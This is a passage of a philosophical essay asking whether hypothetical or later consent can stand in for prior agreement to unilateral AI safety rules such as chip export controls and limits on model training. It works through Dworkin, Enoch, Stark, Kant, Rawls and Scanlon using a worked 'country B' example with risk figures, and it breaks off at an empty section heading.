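# Hypothetical and Subsequent Consent as Substitutes for Prior Agreement to AI Safety Rules

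## AI safety rules that bind people who were not asked

An AI safety rule is a rule intended to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as an attack planned with a model's help or damage from a system that acts in ways its developers did not intend. States make most of these rules, and firms make some. Many apply to people who had no part in making them. One government's decision can determine which chips a laboratory on another continent can buy, or what a foreign company must do before it sells a model.

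The usual defence of power over people is that they agreed to it. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, trace this idea from Hobbes to Rawls. They find that the thinkers in this tradition often disagree about what counts as agreement but share the view that force alone gives nobody authority. Where nobody agreed to a rule, its defender can still argue that people would have agreed if asked under fair conditions (hypothetical consent), or that they came to accept it afterwards (subsequent consent).

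### What counts as such a rule

A unilateral rule is one that a single state, group of states or firm makes and that binds or burdens others who did not agree to it. The rule-maker is whoever makes and enforces it.

Export controls are the clearest example. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect three days later, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics. Its reported aim was to keep Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries, rather than AI safety. But a government that feared a dangerous model would probably also use export controls, because training a large model requires chips.

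The European Union's AI Act is a market-access law that sets conditions for AI systems on the European market. In a declaration of May 2026, which appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the EU describes the Act as covering private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. Because the Act applies according to where a system is supplied or used, a developer in Seoul that wants European customers has to comply with a law on which no Korean voted. Its customers at home may also get the European version if one version of a model is cheaper to build than two.

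Another example is the demand that others stop a training run, the long computation that produces a model from data. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has published a statement calling for international action against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports over 133,000 signatories. A petition binds nobody until someone with power over chips, electricity or money enforces it, at which point it becomes a unilateral rule.

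The campaigners also have a consent argument. Rost cites researchers who hold that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Each side can therefore accuse the other of acting without consent, since whoever stops the run imposes on the developer, and a developer who continues imposes a risk on everyone else. This doesn't settle who needed whose permission, but it means that a world without the rule is not automatically the neutral baseline for judging whether someone is better or worse off.

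### Why agreement rarely comes first

The obvious reason for not asking people first is time. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel on AI presented its first report. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, summarised the report's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of the technology. Treaties are slow by comparison. For example, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, at the United Nations for fourteen years. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, with no promise that it would be binding. The Brazilian ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

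In those talks, any one state can also block a proposal. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. All three produce arms, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) points out. A unanimity rule protects each state from obligations it never accepted, but it does so by giving a veto even to the states with the most to lose.

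For AI in general, countries do not even have a forum in which to cast a veto. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for discussion, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that some countries do not support even that. The United States and China hold most of the advanced chips and computing capacity, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), and neither has much reason to hand decisions to a common body. Chatham House argues in a separate analysis that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both at present, because the United States gains nothing from a treaty when it can regulate its own companies if it chooses, and China cannot accept outside inspectors with access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.

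These obstacles do not excuse a rule-maker equally. When time is too short to ask, nobody knows what the other side would have answered, but a state that holds out has already refused. To claim that it "would have agreed" is to claim something about a better-informed or fairer-minded version of that state. Some rule-makers also helped to cause the lack of agreement they complain about. The United States put five countries under a chip licensing rule in the same week that it opposed binding rules on weapons in Geneva. The two subjects differ, but "there was no way to get agreement" is a weaker excuse for a government that has been turning agreements down.

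### What states and firms had agreed by late 2026

In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted which countries took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* reports that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, were parties to none. The other 68 UN member states were parties to some. The count omits a 2021 UNESCO recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, so the 118 had some involvement in international texts on AI, but those texts are not binding. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warned that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say".

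Attendance has since improved a good deal. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Ten days later, 29 countries, without the United States, founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Attending the Global Dialogue gave countries no vote, however, because there was nothing to vote on.

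The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the closest thing to a general treaty on AI. The Council counts 21 signatories, including every G7 member, but the convention does not yet bind them. Five signatories, including three Council members, must ratify it before it enters into force, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. At the start of September 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a Council member.

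American companies have made looser promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an oversight committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that other executives, including Microsoft's, attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but if it is, it binds the six companies that signed and no one in other countries.

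The two leading powers, the United States and China, agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification system rather than comprehensive governance. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The dialogue, the accord and the convention all leave the size of AI models unlimited. A government that wants a limit soon will have to impose it on others or persuade them one at a time.

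### Forms of consent

Consent is an act by which a person changes what others may do to her or what she owes them. Without it, a surgeon's cut is an assault. The political philosopher A. John Simmons sets out the conditions for consent in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). People who consent must be competent, know the crucial facts, intend to consent, and act voluntarily, free of coercion and unfair bargaining advantage. What they consent to must also be acceptable, which rules out selling oneself into slavery. Consent may be express or tacit, as when people keep silent when silence is clearly a choice.

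Simmons is wary of letting some people consent for others. It seems to him that a majority's authority over a dissenter depends on the dissenter having agreed earlier to accept majority decisions. By that standard, the wishes of nearly 100 states in Geneva, however reasonable, do not count as the consent of other states. The same doubt applies within a country, because its government may agree to things its citizens would reject.

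The forms of consent that matter for unilateral rules differ in whether and when people agree. For example, if a pipe bursts in an empty house, a neighbour might break a window to reach the tap before the owner can agree.

- *Prior consent* is actual agreement before the act. The owner says on the phone, "Go ahead, break it."
- *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that she did not give but would have given under stated conditions. She was on a plane; had the neighbour reached her, she would have said yes.
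- *Presumed consent* is a way of acting: the neighbour cannot reach her and goes by the best guess that she would agree. The guess can be wrong. Perhaps she would sooner have a flood than a stranger in her study.
- *Subsequent consent* is actual agreement after the act. She lands, hears the story and accepts what the neighbour did.

Relief at finding the carpet dry is endorsement, but not yet subsequent consent. Endorsement is a wider term for any later approval, from gratitude to copying the rule. Under David Estlund's "normative consent", a refusal has no force when it would be wrong to refuse. This is a different idea because it does not depend on what anyone said or would have said.

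Simmons counts only one version of hypothetical consent as a genuine appeal to consent, the appeal to what people would have agreed to had they been able to answer. His example is medical treatment for an unconscious casualty. In his view, an appeal to what perfectly rational people would accept, or to what real people would have said if pressed, is an argument that the arrangement is good or acceptable, and talk of consent adds nothing to it. The version he accepts is hard to apply to AI rules that bind governments, because governments can nearly always be asked.

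### Good reasons and the right to impose

This verdict rests on a distinction that Simmons drew in his 1999 essay *Justification and Legitimacy*. Justifying a state means showing that its general merits make it good to have and better than the alternatives. Showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply, which depends on its interactions with each of them. An excellent accountant, for example, still has no right to do a stranger's taxes and send the bill. Simmons holds that legitimacy requires actual consent, and he accepts the uncomfortable result that existing states mostly lack it.

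The distinction also applies to individual rules. If a limit on training would prevent a disaster and was the best limit available, that would justify having it, but would leave open whether a particular coalition may impose it on a particular country. Estlund calls the mistake of skipping this second step the "expert/boss fallacy". As Rost summarises it, superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

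Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate, even without consent, when people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do. If so, a good enough safety rule could bind a country that never agreed to it, and finding substitutes for prior consent would matter much less. But in Rost's account, Raz's test relies on people being able to judge the authority's track record. A new rule against a danger that nobody has yet seen has no such record.

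Harming someone is likewise different from wronging her. To harm her is to make her worse off than she would have been, or than some other baseline, while to wrong her is to violate what one owes her. A man who borrows his neighbour's car without asking and returns it washed, with a full tank, has wronged her without harming her. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the old baker but wrongs nobody. A rule-maker who proves that a rule left everyone safer has therefore answered the charge of harm, but has not shown that the rule wronged no one.

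### Country B

Suppose a few countries together control an input that nobody can make advanced chips without. They come to believe that AI models above a certain size could escape human control and cause harm across borders. They act in good faith, and the fear is reasonable. So, without asking country B, they announce that no one there may train a model above that size, and that they will stop supplying the input if anyone does. B has capable engineers and plans of its own.

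The case is simplified, but it resembles real policy. The United States has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands and Japan, which also make such equipment, later adopted their own controls. The coalition may well have a justification, but it does not have B's agreement, and its defenders will offer first hypothetical and then subsequent consent as a substitute. If B would have agreed to the limit under fair conditions, does the coalition still wrong B by imposing it without asking? If B does agree some years later, does that change anything about what the coalition did, or only about what it may do from then on?

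## What hypothetical consent can and cannot justify

When the coalition tells country B "you would have agreed to this limit", it may mean that the limit is good, that it fits what B already cares about, or that B must obey it. Philosophers have two standard objections to such arguments. The first is that an agreement nobody made can't bind anyone. The second, which Simmons shares, is that appealing to hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the reasons people would have had for agreeing.

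### Agreement that nobody gave

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the first objection against John Rawls. Rawls had defended two principles of justice by imagining people who must agree on rules for their society before they learn their own talents, tastes or convictions. Dworkin was willing to suppose that such people would choose Rawls's principles, but he asked why that should matter to anyone who had never been in their position. A real contract is itself a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed, but Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and so gives no such reason.

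His example is a poker game. In the middle of a hand, the players find that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, and another refuses because she knows she is going to win. She would certainly have agreed to this if someone had raised the possibility before the game. But pointing this out only helps show how fair the suggestion is. If she could prove that it was unfair, no promise would bind her to accept it, because she never made one.

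In two of Dworkin's other cases, the claim is even weaker. A player might have agreed to a rule beforehand only because she badly wanted to play and would have given in to anyone who insisted. She can admit this and count herself lucky that nobody did. Similarly, if B would have agreed to the limit because it needed the coalition's input, its agreement would reflect the strength of the coalition's bargaining position. In the other case, an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before she learned it was valuable, does not have to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Nor can the coalition now hold B to a limit it would have signed ten years ago, when it had no engineers able to train a large model.

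Dworkin was writing about contracts, which create obligations. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out the same objection as it applies to permission. To consent is to exercise a power, and a power has its normal effect only when someone exercises it. Telling an owner that she would have agreed to lend her things is no more use than telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances.

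Like Simmons, Dworkin allowed an exception for the unconscious patient. Suppose a doctor has every reason to think that a bleeding man would agree to a transfusion, and gives him one. If he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns her, she can still defend herself by saying that he would have agreed at the time. He lost nothing by not being asked, since his will at that moment already favoured the treatment. The coalition could use this defence only if it could say that B, as it is today, would agree, and B, unlike the patient, can be asked.

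### The reasons behind the agreement

Why would an unconscious patient have agreed to a transfusion? Presumably because she wants to go on living, and because there are people and projects she cares about. But these already look like reasons enough to treat her. Enoch turns this thought into what he calls the transitivity argument. He uses "normative upshot" for whatever the hypothetical consent is supposed to bring about, such as a doctor's permission to treat or a state's right to rule. The "underlying reasons" are whatever would lead the person to consent in the imagined conditions. The argument has five steps:

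1. The upshot holds because of the hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent because of the underlying reasons.
3. "Because of" is transitive: if X holds because of Y, and Y because of Z, then X holds because of Z.
4. So the upshot holds because of the underlying reasons.
5. So the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the upshot.

In B's case, the coalition says that it may impose the limit because B would have agreed to it, and B would have agreed because of the danger from very large models. But if the limit is justified at all, that danger justifies it, and B's hypothetical agreement is unnecessary.

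Step 1 is the claim under attack, so a defender of hypothetical consent has to find the fault in a later step. Denying step 2 means holding that nothing explains why the person would agree. Enoch finds this implausible because defenders choose their imaginary conditions (the patient is awake, the citizen is rational) so that the person will respond better to the reasons that exist.

Step 3 is harder to judge because "because" can refer to a cause or to a justification. A patient might agree to treatment out of blind faith in doctors, which would explain her agreement but wouldn't be a good reason for the treatment. "Because" would then have different meanings in steps 1 and 2, so the two steps couldn't be combined. But this objection doesn't apply to the claim that people would have agreed *if they had been rational*, since both steps then concern good reasons.

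Enoch himself accepts everything up to step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He draws an analogy with explanation in the sciences. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process requires only that a substance dissolve, the substance's solubility explains the process better than its particular structure does, even though the solubility depends on the structure. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion from fear of death, from a sense of duty to her family, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If a doctor may treat her in roughly all and only the cases where she would agree, whatever her motive, then the fact that she would agree matters after all.

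Whether this works depends on the imagined conditions. Enoch describes someone about to walk onto a bridge that she does not know is unsafe. A bystander who shares no language with her holds her back. It makes no difference why she would have changed her plans had she known about the bridge, only that she would have. The condition "had she been rational" does worse, because to ask what a rational person would accept is already to ask what good reasons there are. (Enoch makes an exception where "rational" means only choosing effective means to one's own ends.)

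The coalition therefore does better to claim that B would agree if it had seen the coalition's evidence than to claim that B would agree if it were reasonable. But the coalition can usually share its evidence, whereas the bystander at the bridge has no time to find an interpreter. If B reads the evidence and still refuses, the claim was false. A coalition that cannot share its evidence, perhaps because doing so would teach B how to build the dangerous model, has a somewhat stronger case, though B must then take the claim on trust.

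Even if the transitivity argument succeeds, hypothetical consent can serve as evidence of what is right. Enoch points out that a Christian may ask "What would Jesus do?" to find out what is right, without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. This helps only when it is easier to know what someone would do than to weigh the reasons directly, which Enoch thinks is unusual.

If B's own regulator had proposed the same size limit a year before the coalition acted, that would be decent evidence that a country in B's position can bear the burden, which outsiders find difficult to judge. If the coalition instead predicts B's consent by imagining that B shares the coalition's opinions, the prediction is worthless as evidence because it only repeats those opinions. B's actual refusal is also evidence, and it may be a sign that the limit is a heavier burden than the coalition supposed.

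### Five patients

Enoch combines the two objections into a dilemma, using a distinction that Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, drew between two kinds of consent theory. In a will-based theory, consent matters because the person has chosen. In a reason-based theory, it matters because it shows that she has good reason to accept the arrangement. Someone who relies on hypothetical consent has to decide which theory she is using. If it is will-based, Dworkin's objection applies, because a person who would have chosen something has not chosen it. If it is reason-based, the transitivity argument applies. The coalition may be tempted to switch between the two. When B objects that it never chose the limit, the coalition can cite the danger, and when B disputes the danger, the coalition can reply that B would accept the limit if it thought clearly.

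To resolve this problem, Enoch imagines five patients who will die without a blood transfusion. Three are unconscious. If they were awake, the first would gladly agree, the second would refuse because he is terrified of needles, and the third would refuse because she is a Christian Scientist and her religion, as Enoch describes it, forbids the treatment. The other two patients are conscious and refuse, one from the same fear of needles and the other for the same religious reason.

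Enoch thinks that the doctor may, and perhaps must, treat the first patient and the unconscious anxious man. He is unsure about the other cases, but he is sure that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the anxious man, whether they are awake or not. Both would refuse treatment if awake, and we can suppose that both would accept it if fully rational, because he would lose his fear and she would lose her faith. So neither hypothetical answer can explain the difference. Their feelings afterwards do not explain it either, because Enoch thinks it would remain even if the Christian Scientist were perfectly happy to have survived.

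Enoch attributes the difference to her deeper commitment to refusing. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle but may well wish he didn't, while the Christian Scientist wants to refuse and to remain someone who would refuse. Enoch follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in holding that people's desires about their own desires show which ones they identify with. For Enoch, overriding a desire that someone identifies with is an "assault on the self", but overriding a phobia is not. He calls the value at stake nonalienation, which means being treated in line with one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value, provided that the imagined conditions reveal a person's commitments and exclude influences like panic.

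A critic could reply that the patient's commitments now provide all the justification and that consent again provides none. Enoch answers that the doctor does not have to care which doctrine the patient holds, since a Jehovah's Witness would have the same claim on her as a Christian Scientist. The commitment matters because it is the patient's own.

Enoch also considers an unconscious believer who is fully committed but who, if awake, would have lost his nerve and asked for the blood. If only commitments counted, the doctor should treat him like a steadfast believer. If only hypothetical consent counted, the doctor should treat him like a patient with no religious objection. Enoch suspects that neither view is right and that both commitments and hypothetical consent count. This is weak support, since he admits he finds the case unclear. But he is also tempted to say he no longer cares which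 of the two descriptions is correct, and it rarely makes a difference for the doctor.

It may make a difference for the coalition, because a government can easily act against its country's commitments. If B's constitution and treaties commit it to protecting people from this kind of danger, and its ministers refuse the limit out of wounded pride a few weeks before an election, their refusal resembles that of a patient who fears needles. But if B has spent fifty years trying to escape its dependence on foreign technology, and most of its citizens regard this as the country's purpose, the refusal is more like the Christian Scientist's, and the limit is alienating even if it is wise.

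The comparison is loose, however. Enoch writes about persons, and a country has no single self. B's ministers, engineers and voters may have different commitments. Enoch also notes that we may not want a state to diagnose its own citizens' deep commitments. It is worse for foreign governments to diagnose B's, since they already prefer a particular diagnosis.

### The final say

Some violations of autonomy do not touch a deep commitment. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, will not pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway. If she still refuses, she does not threaten anything he has built his life around, but she does violate his autonomy, because whether to salt his dinner is his decision. Enoch calls this second value sovereignty. "Final say" is a safer name where states are involved, because states claim a sovereignty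 of their own.

Hypothetical consent cannot serve this value. If the decision is his and he has made it, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Enoch allows some gentle correction. An editor who fixes an obvious slip in a composer's score may well be respecting her decision about the music. But if the composer insists that it is not a mistake, the editor can no longer claim to be respecting her decision, although he might still claim to be faithful to her deeper commitments.

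Enoch uses both values to explain his judgments about the patients:

| Patient | Is nonalienation at stake? | Is the final say at stake? | Enoch's judgment on the transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | No | Not in the same way | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | No | Not in the same way | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Not in the same way | Unsure; morally problematic |
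| Conscious, afraid of needles | Hardly | Yes | Unsure |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes | Unsure; worse than for the conscious anxious man |

The importance of having the final say varies with the subject. Enoch thinks it matters most in consent to sex, where no claim about what a person would have agreed to can make up for her refusal, and nearly as much in politics. People care whether the laws fit their values, but they care especially about who gets to decide. A dictatorship that governed in perfect harmony with its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, though Enoch grants that the harmony would count in its favour. He finds it "entirely ludicrous" for one side in a political deadlock to coerce the other and then claim that nobody has lost any liberty because the losers would accept the policy under suitable conditions. He concludes that attempts to base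 legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

Enoch (2020) repeats the point in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, arguing that a policy may match a person's deep commitments and still infringe her final say if the state enforces it without her actual consent. This fits B's case closely. *How nudging upsets autonomy*, a later paper of his, describes a further value that depends on both the match and the final say, which is living by one's commitments *because* one had the final say. If he is right, B loses something even under a limit that matches its principles exactly, because somebody else applies those principles to it. Still, Enoch holds that hypothetical consent can make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible, so a coalition that takes B's commitments into account does better than one that ignores them.

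The coalition can fairly reply to the salt example that too much salt harms only the man who eats it, whereas a model that escapes control in B could harm people in other countries, so the decision was never B's alone. But this reply does not rely on hypothetical consent. Someone who stops a neighbour from lighting a bonfire beside a dry forest does not have to claim that the neighbour would have agreed. The reply also does not show that the few countries that happen to control the supply may decide for the rest. If outsiders should have a say because the danger reaches them, then so should everyone it reaches, including B and many countries that make no chipmaking equipment.

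### Good principles without a right to enforce them

Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that hypothetical consent binds nobody but argues that this does little harm to the theories that use it. In her example, a man weeds her garden without asking and demands $25, arguing that she would have agreed to that price. He has no right to the money, though he could have made her pay if she had actually agreed. A theorist who wants consent to permit the use of force therefore needs actual consent.

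But she argues that most of these theorists use hypothetical consent to show that certain principles are justified, not to license force. They base the duty to obey on something else. Rawls, for example, appeals to a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to us.

Stark calls a principle "legitimate" where Simmons would call it "justified". She also points out that a good government does not bind everyone. Canada's government may be entirely legitimate, but an American in the United States has no duty to obey it.

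If hypothetical consent only shows that principles are good, though, the second objection seems to return, since whatever makes them good would do so without it. Stark answers that this depends on why the principles are just. If ideally placed people would choose certain principles because those principles are just, the hypothetical choice is only evidence of their justice. But the principles may instead be just because such people would choose them, much as the winner of a fair lottery is the right winner simply because the draw was fair. The argument then depends on the hypothetical agreement. Stark thinks that Rawls and Thomas Nagel, another philosopher in the same tradition, mean it in this second way. They want principles that can be justified to everyone in societies where people disagree about morality, so they cannot start from a moral theory that only some people hold.

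This answers the charge that the argument is empty, but the answer depends heavily on the choice of conditions, since a different set of ideal people might choose different principles. The argument also differs from the lottery, which actually takes place and has a result everyone can see. The ideal choosers never meet, so somebody has to work out what they would have said, and in B's case the coalition does this.

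Stark's view still helps the coalition. As Enoch reads her, a person's hypothetical consent bears on her own reasons for acting, and not directly on how others may treat her. So if the coalition has reasoned fairly about what all sides could accept, it can argue to B that B has good reason to adopt the limit itself. B's government ought to take that argument seriously, and if it has no answer and refuses anyway, it is open to criticism.

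Having good reasons to accept the limit does not make its enforcement voluntary. Stark observes that a patient may have excellent reasons for an operation, but if the surgeon operates against her will, she has not undergone it voluntarily. Stark therefore thinks it somewhat misleading of Rawls and Nagel to suggest that their theories bring political rule close to a voluntary arrangement.

Rawls's natural duty would not solve this problem for the coalition, because it concerns institutions that already apply to people, and B disputes that the coalition's limit applies to it. Perhaps the coalition needs nobody's permission to stop selling its input, since sellers can usually choose their customers. But it also announced that no one in B may train a model above a certain size. If B's engineers did so with chips they already had, the fact that B would have agreed to the limit would not show that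 they had disobeyed anyone.

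## Which conditions are fair, and what people would be agreeing to

Whether country B would have agreed to the coalition's limit depends on the conditions under which we imagine asking it. Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon each proposed a test they considered fair, but the tests give different results for the same rule. The answer also depends on what B would be agreeing to, since B might agree that somebody should prevent a catastrophe but still reject this limit or this coalition.

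To compare the tests, suppose the limit would cost B 2% of its future wealth, the share that larger models would have added. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy all of B's future wealth. The coalition thinks the limit would cut the risk of catastrophe from 4% to 1%, while B thinks it would cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.3%. Both are sincere and have read the same evidence.

If B simply wants the highest expected wealth, removing one percentage point of risk is worth about 1% of its wealth. B should then accept the limit only if it removes at least two points.

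| Estimate that B acts on | Risk without the limit | Risk with the limit | Points of risk removed | After subtracting the cost of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition's | 4% | 1% | 3 | +1 |
| Equal weight on both | 2.2% | 0.65% | 1.55 | −0.45 |
| B's own | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 | −1.9 |

Even if B gives the coalition's estimate as much weight as its own, it still expects the limit to do more harm than good, so it refuses.

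### Kant: what a whole people could agree to

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant treated the social contract as a test for laws rather than as a historical event. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, and counts as just if they could, even if they would probably refuse when asked. His example is a war tax. If everyone pays in proportion, subjects who think the war unnecessary can't call the tax unjust, because the war may be unavoidable and they are not entitled to judge whether it is. But if the ruler burdens some estate owners and exempts others of the same class, the subjects may protest, because a whole people could never agree to that.

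The coalition's rule would have a serious fault, and fail this test, if the coalition's own laboratories went on training models above the size that it forbids in B, because the limit would then resemble the tax with exemptions. If the same limit applies to everyone, the rule passes. Unfortunately, having no limit probably passes too, since a people could possibly agree to run a small risk in order to be richer. Kant's test can't show which of two laws is better when people could accept both, and the result is the same whether the risk is 4% or 0.4%.

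Kant also had in mind a legislator and its own people. He wrote that one person's will cannot decide anything for another without injustice, so he thought law must come from the united will of all. B's citizens have no share in the coalition's will. Without the requirement of a united will, Kant's view that subjects must not judge whether the war is necessary would become alarming, because anyone who controlled the chips and could point to a possible danger could command everyone else.

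### Rawls: choosing without knowing who one is

Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or convictions. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says the veil also hides their class, race, gender and generation, but they still know general facts about economics, psychology and social organisation. Since they don't know what would benefit them, they can't tailor the principles to their own advantage.

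Suppose that people behind the veil have an even chance of living in B or in the coalition, and that a catastrophe would ruin both equally. The limit costs B two points and the coalition nothing, so the expected cost is one point. With equal weight on both estimates, the limit removes 1.55 points of risk. People who want the highest expected wealth would therefore accept the limit that B refuses. But they accept it only because they spread B's cost over people who will never pay it. A coalition that appeals to this result ought to actually share the cost.

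*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two predictions about what people would choose behind the veil. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the overall return. Rawls thought they would be more cautious and follow "maximin", which means choosing the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin gives no reason to accept or reject the limit, because the worst outcome is a catastrophe either way. The limit only changes how likely the catastrophe is, and maximin ignores probabilities.

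The people behind the veil also need some information about the risk. Rawls lets them know general facts, which would include the true probability, but nobody knows what it is. Whoever runs the thought experiment has to give them one side's estimate, or give them both and let them decide how much weight each deserves.

### Scanlon: what someone could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. His test has no veil, so the people in it know who they are, and they look for principles that others with the same aim could also accept. Each objection has to come from one person's standpoint, so small benefits to a great many people don't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on the alternatives, so B can't reject the limit just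 because it is expensive if every alternative would give somebody else a stronger objection.

By the coalition's figures, everyone faces three extra points of risk without the limit, which outweighs B's objection that it would lose two points with it. But B can still object to bearing the whole loss. If the coalition is as rich as B and faces the same catastrophe, it could bear the full two-point loss itself and still come out one point ahead. By B's figures, the others would gain a tenth of a point and B would lose two, so B can reject the limit outright.

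Under Scanlon's test, B can therefore reasonably reject a limit that burdens B alone, on either estimate of the risk. Either the coalition could easily share the burden, or the limit isn't worth having. The test doesn't settle which estimate is right.

### Thin and thick conditions

The three tests leave the coalition with a dilemma about how far to idealise B. Under thin conditions, B sees all the evidence and nobody threatens it, but it otherwise judges as it does now. In the example, B has already seen the evidence and refuses. Under thick conditions, B also judges the risk *correctly*. B then agrees, provided that the coalition's estimate is correct, which is the point in dispute. Enoch's worry about imagining what someone would accept "had she been rational" applies equally to imagining that she has the right probabilities.

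The example shows how much the conditions have to specify. Suppose B gives weight *w* to the coalition's estimate and 1 − *w* to its own. B then expects the limit to remove 3*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) points of risk, and agrees once this reaches 2, which happens when *w* is about 66%. So when the coalition claims that B would have agreed under fair conditions, it is claiming that those conditions would give the coalition's estimate about twice the weight of B's.

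If the coalition pays half the cost, the limit only has to remove one point, and B agrees when *w* is about 31%. Sharing the cost makes it much easier to believe that B would agree.

A good forecasting record could help justify a weight of 66%, but nobody has a record of forecasting a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Counting experts helps only if their judgements are independent. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that research on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) carries the moral and empirical assumptions of a small group clustered around a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area and heavily dependent on very rich donors. They want many more people to help decide which risks are worth taking. If the coalition's 4% comes from ten experts with the same training and the same funders, it deserves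 less weight than an estimate from ten independent experts.

An unrepresentative estimate can still be right, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge of the moral views they criticise. B's estimate also suits B, since a country that wants to build large models would like them to be safe.

The calculation also assumes that losing everything is exactly fifty times as bad as losing 2%. Most people would probably say it is worse than that. If B thought it was about 30% worse, equal weights would be enough for B to agree. But somebody also has to choose this number on B's behalf, and the coalition has an obvious reason to choose a high one.

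The coalition could pay B for its actual agreement instead of relying on a guess about what an idealised B would accept. On its own estimate, B would accept the limit if the coalition paid 95% of the cost, or 1.9 of the two points. The coalition expects to gain three points, so it should be glad to pay if it believes its figures. If it won't pay anything, there is reason to suspect that it is less sure of the 4% than it claims. However, a country that expects payment has a reason to understate the risk.

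### The goal, the rule and the rule-maker

Even if everybody wants to prevent a catastrophe and the limit would help to prevent one, the coalition can't conclude that everybody would agree to the limit. B wants to prevent a catastrophe, but by its own estimate the limit isn't worth its cost. It might prefer inspections that cost 0.05% of its wealth and removed the same tenth of a percentage point of risk.

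Agreeing to a rule also does not imply agreeing to who makes it. B might accept this limit from a body in which it had a vote but reject it from the coalition, because whoever sets the limit this year can lower it next year. If B suspects that the coalition would one day use the limit to protect its own companies, it has a good reason to refuse even if it thinks the present figure is exactly right.

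Even people who agree on the goal may understand it differently. Cremer and Kemp point out that under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition, existential catastrophes include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, even if people go on living well. Someone who accepts this definition could regard a permanent limit on AI as a catastrophe, so two governments could sign the same declaration against existential catastrophe and want opposite policies.

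### States or persons

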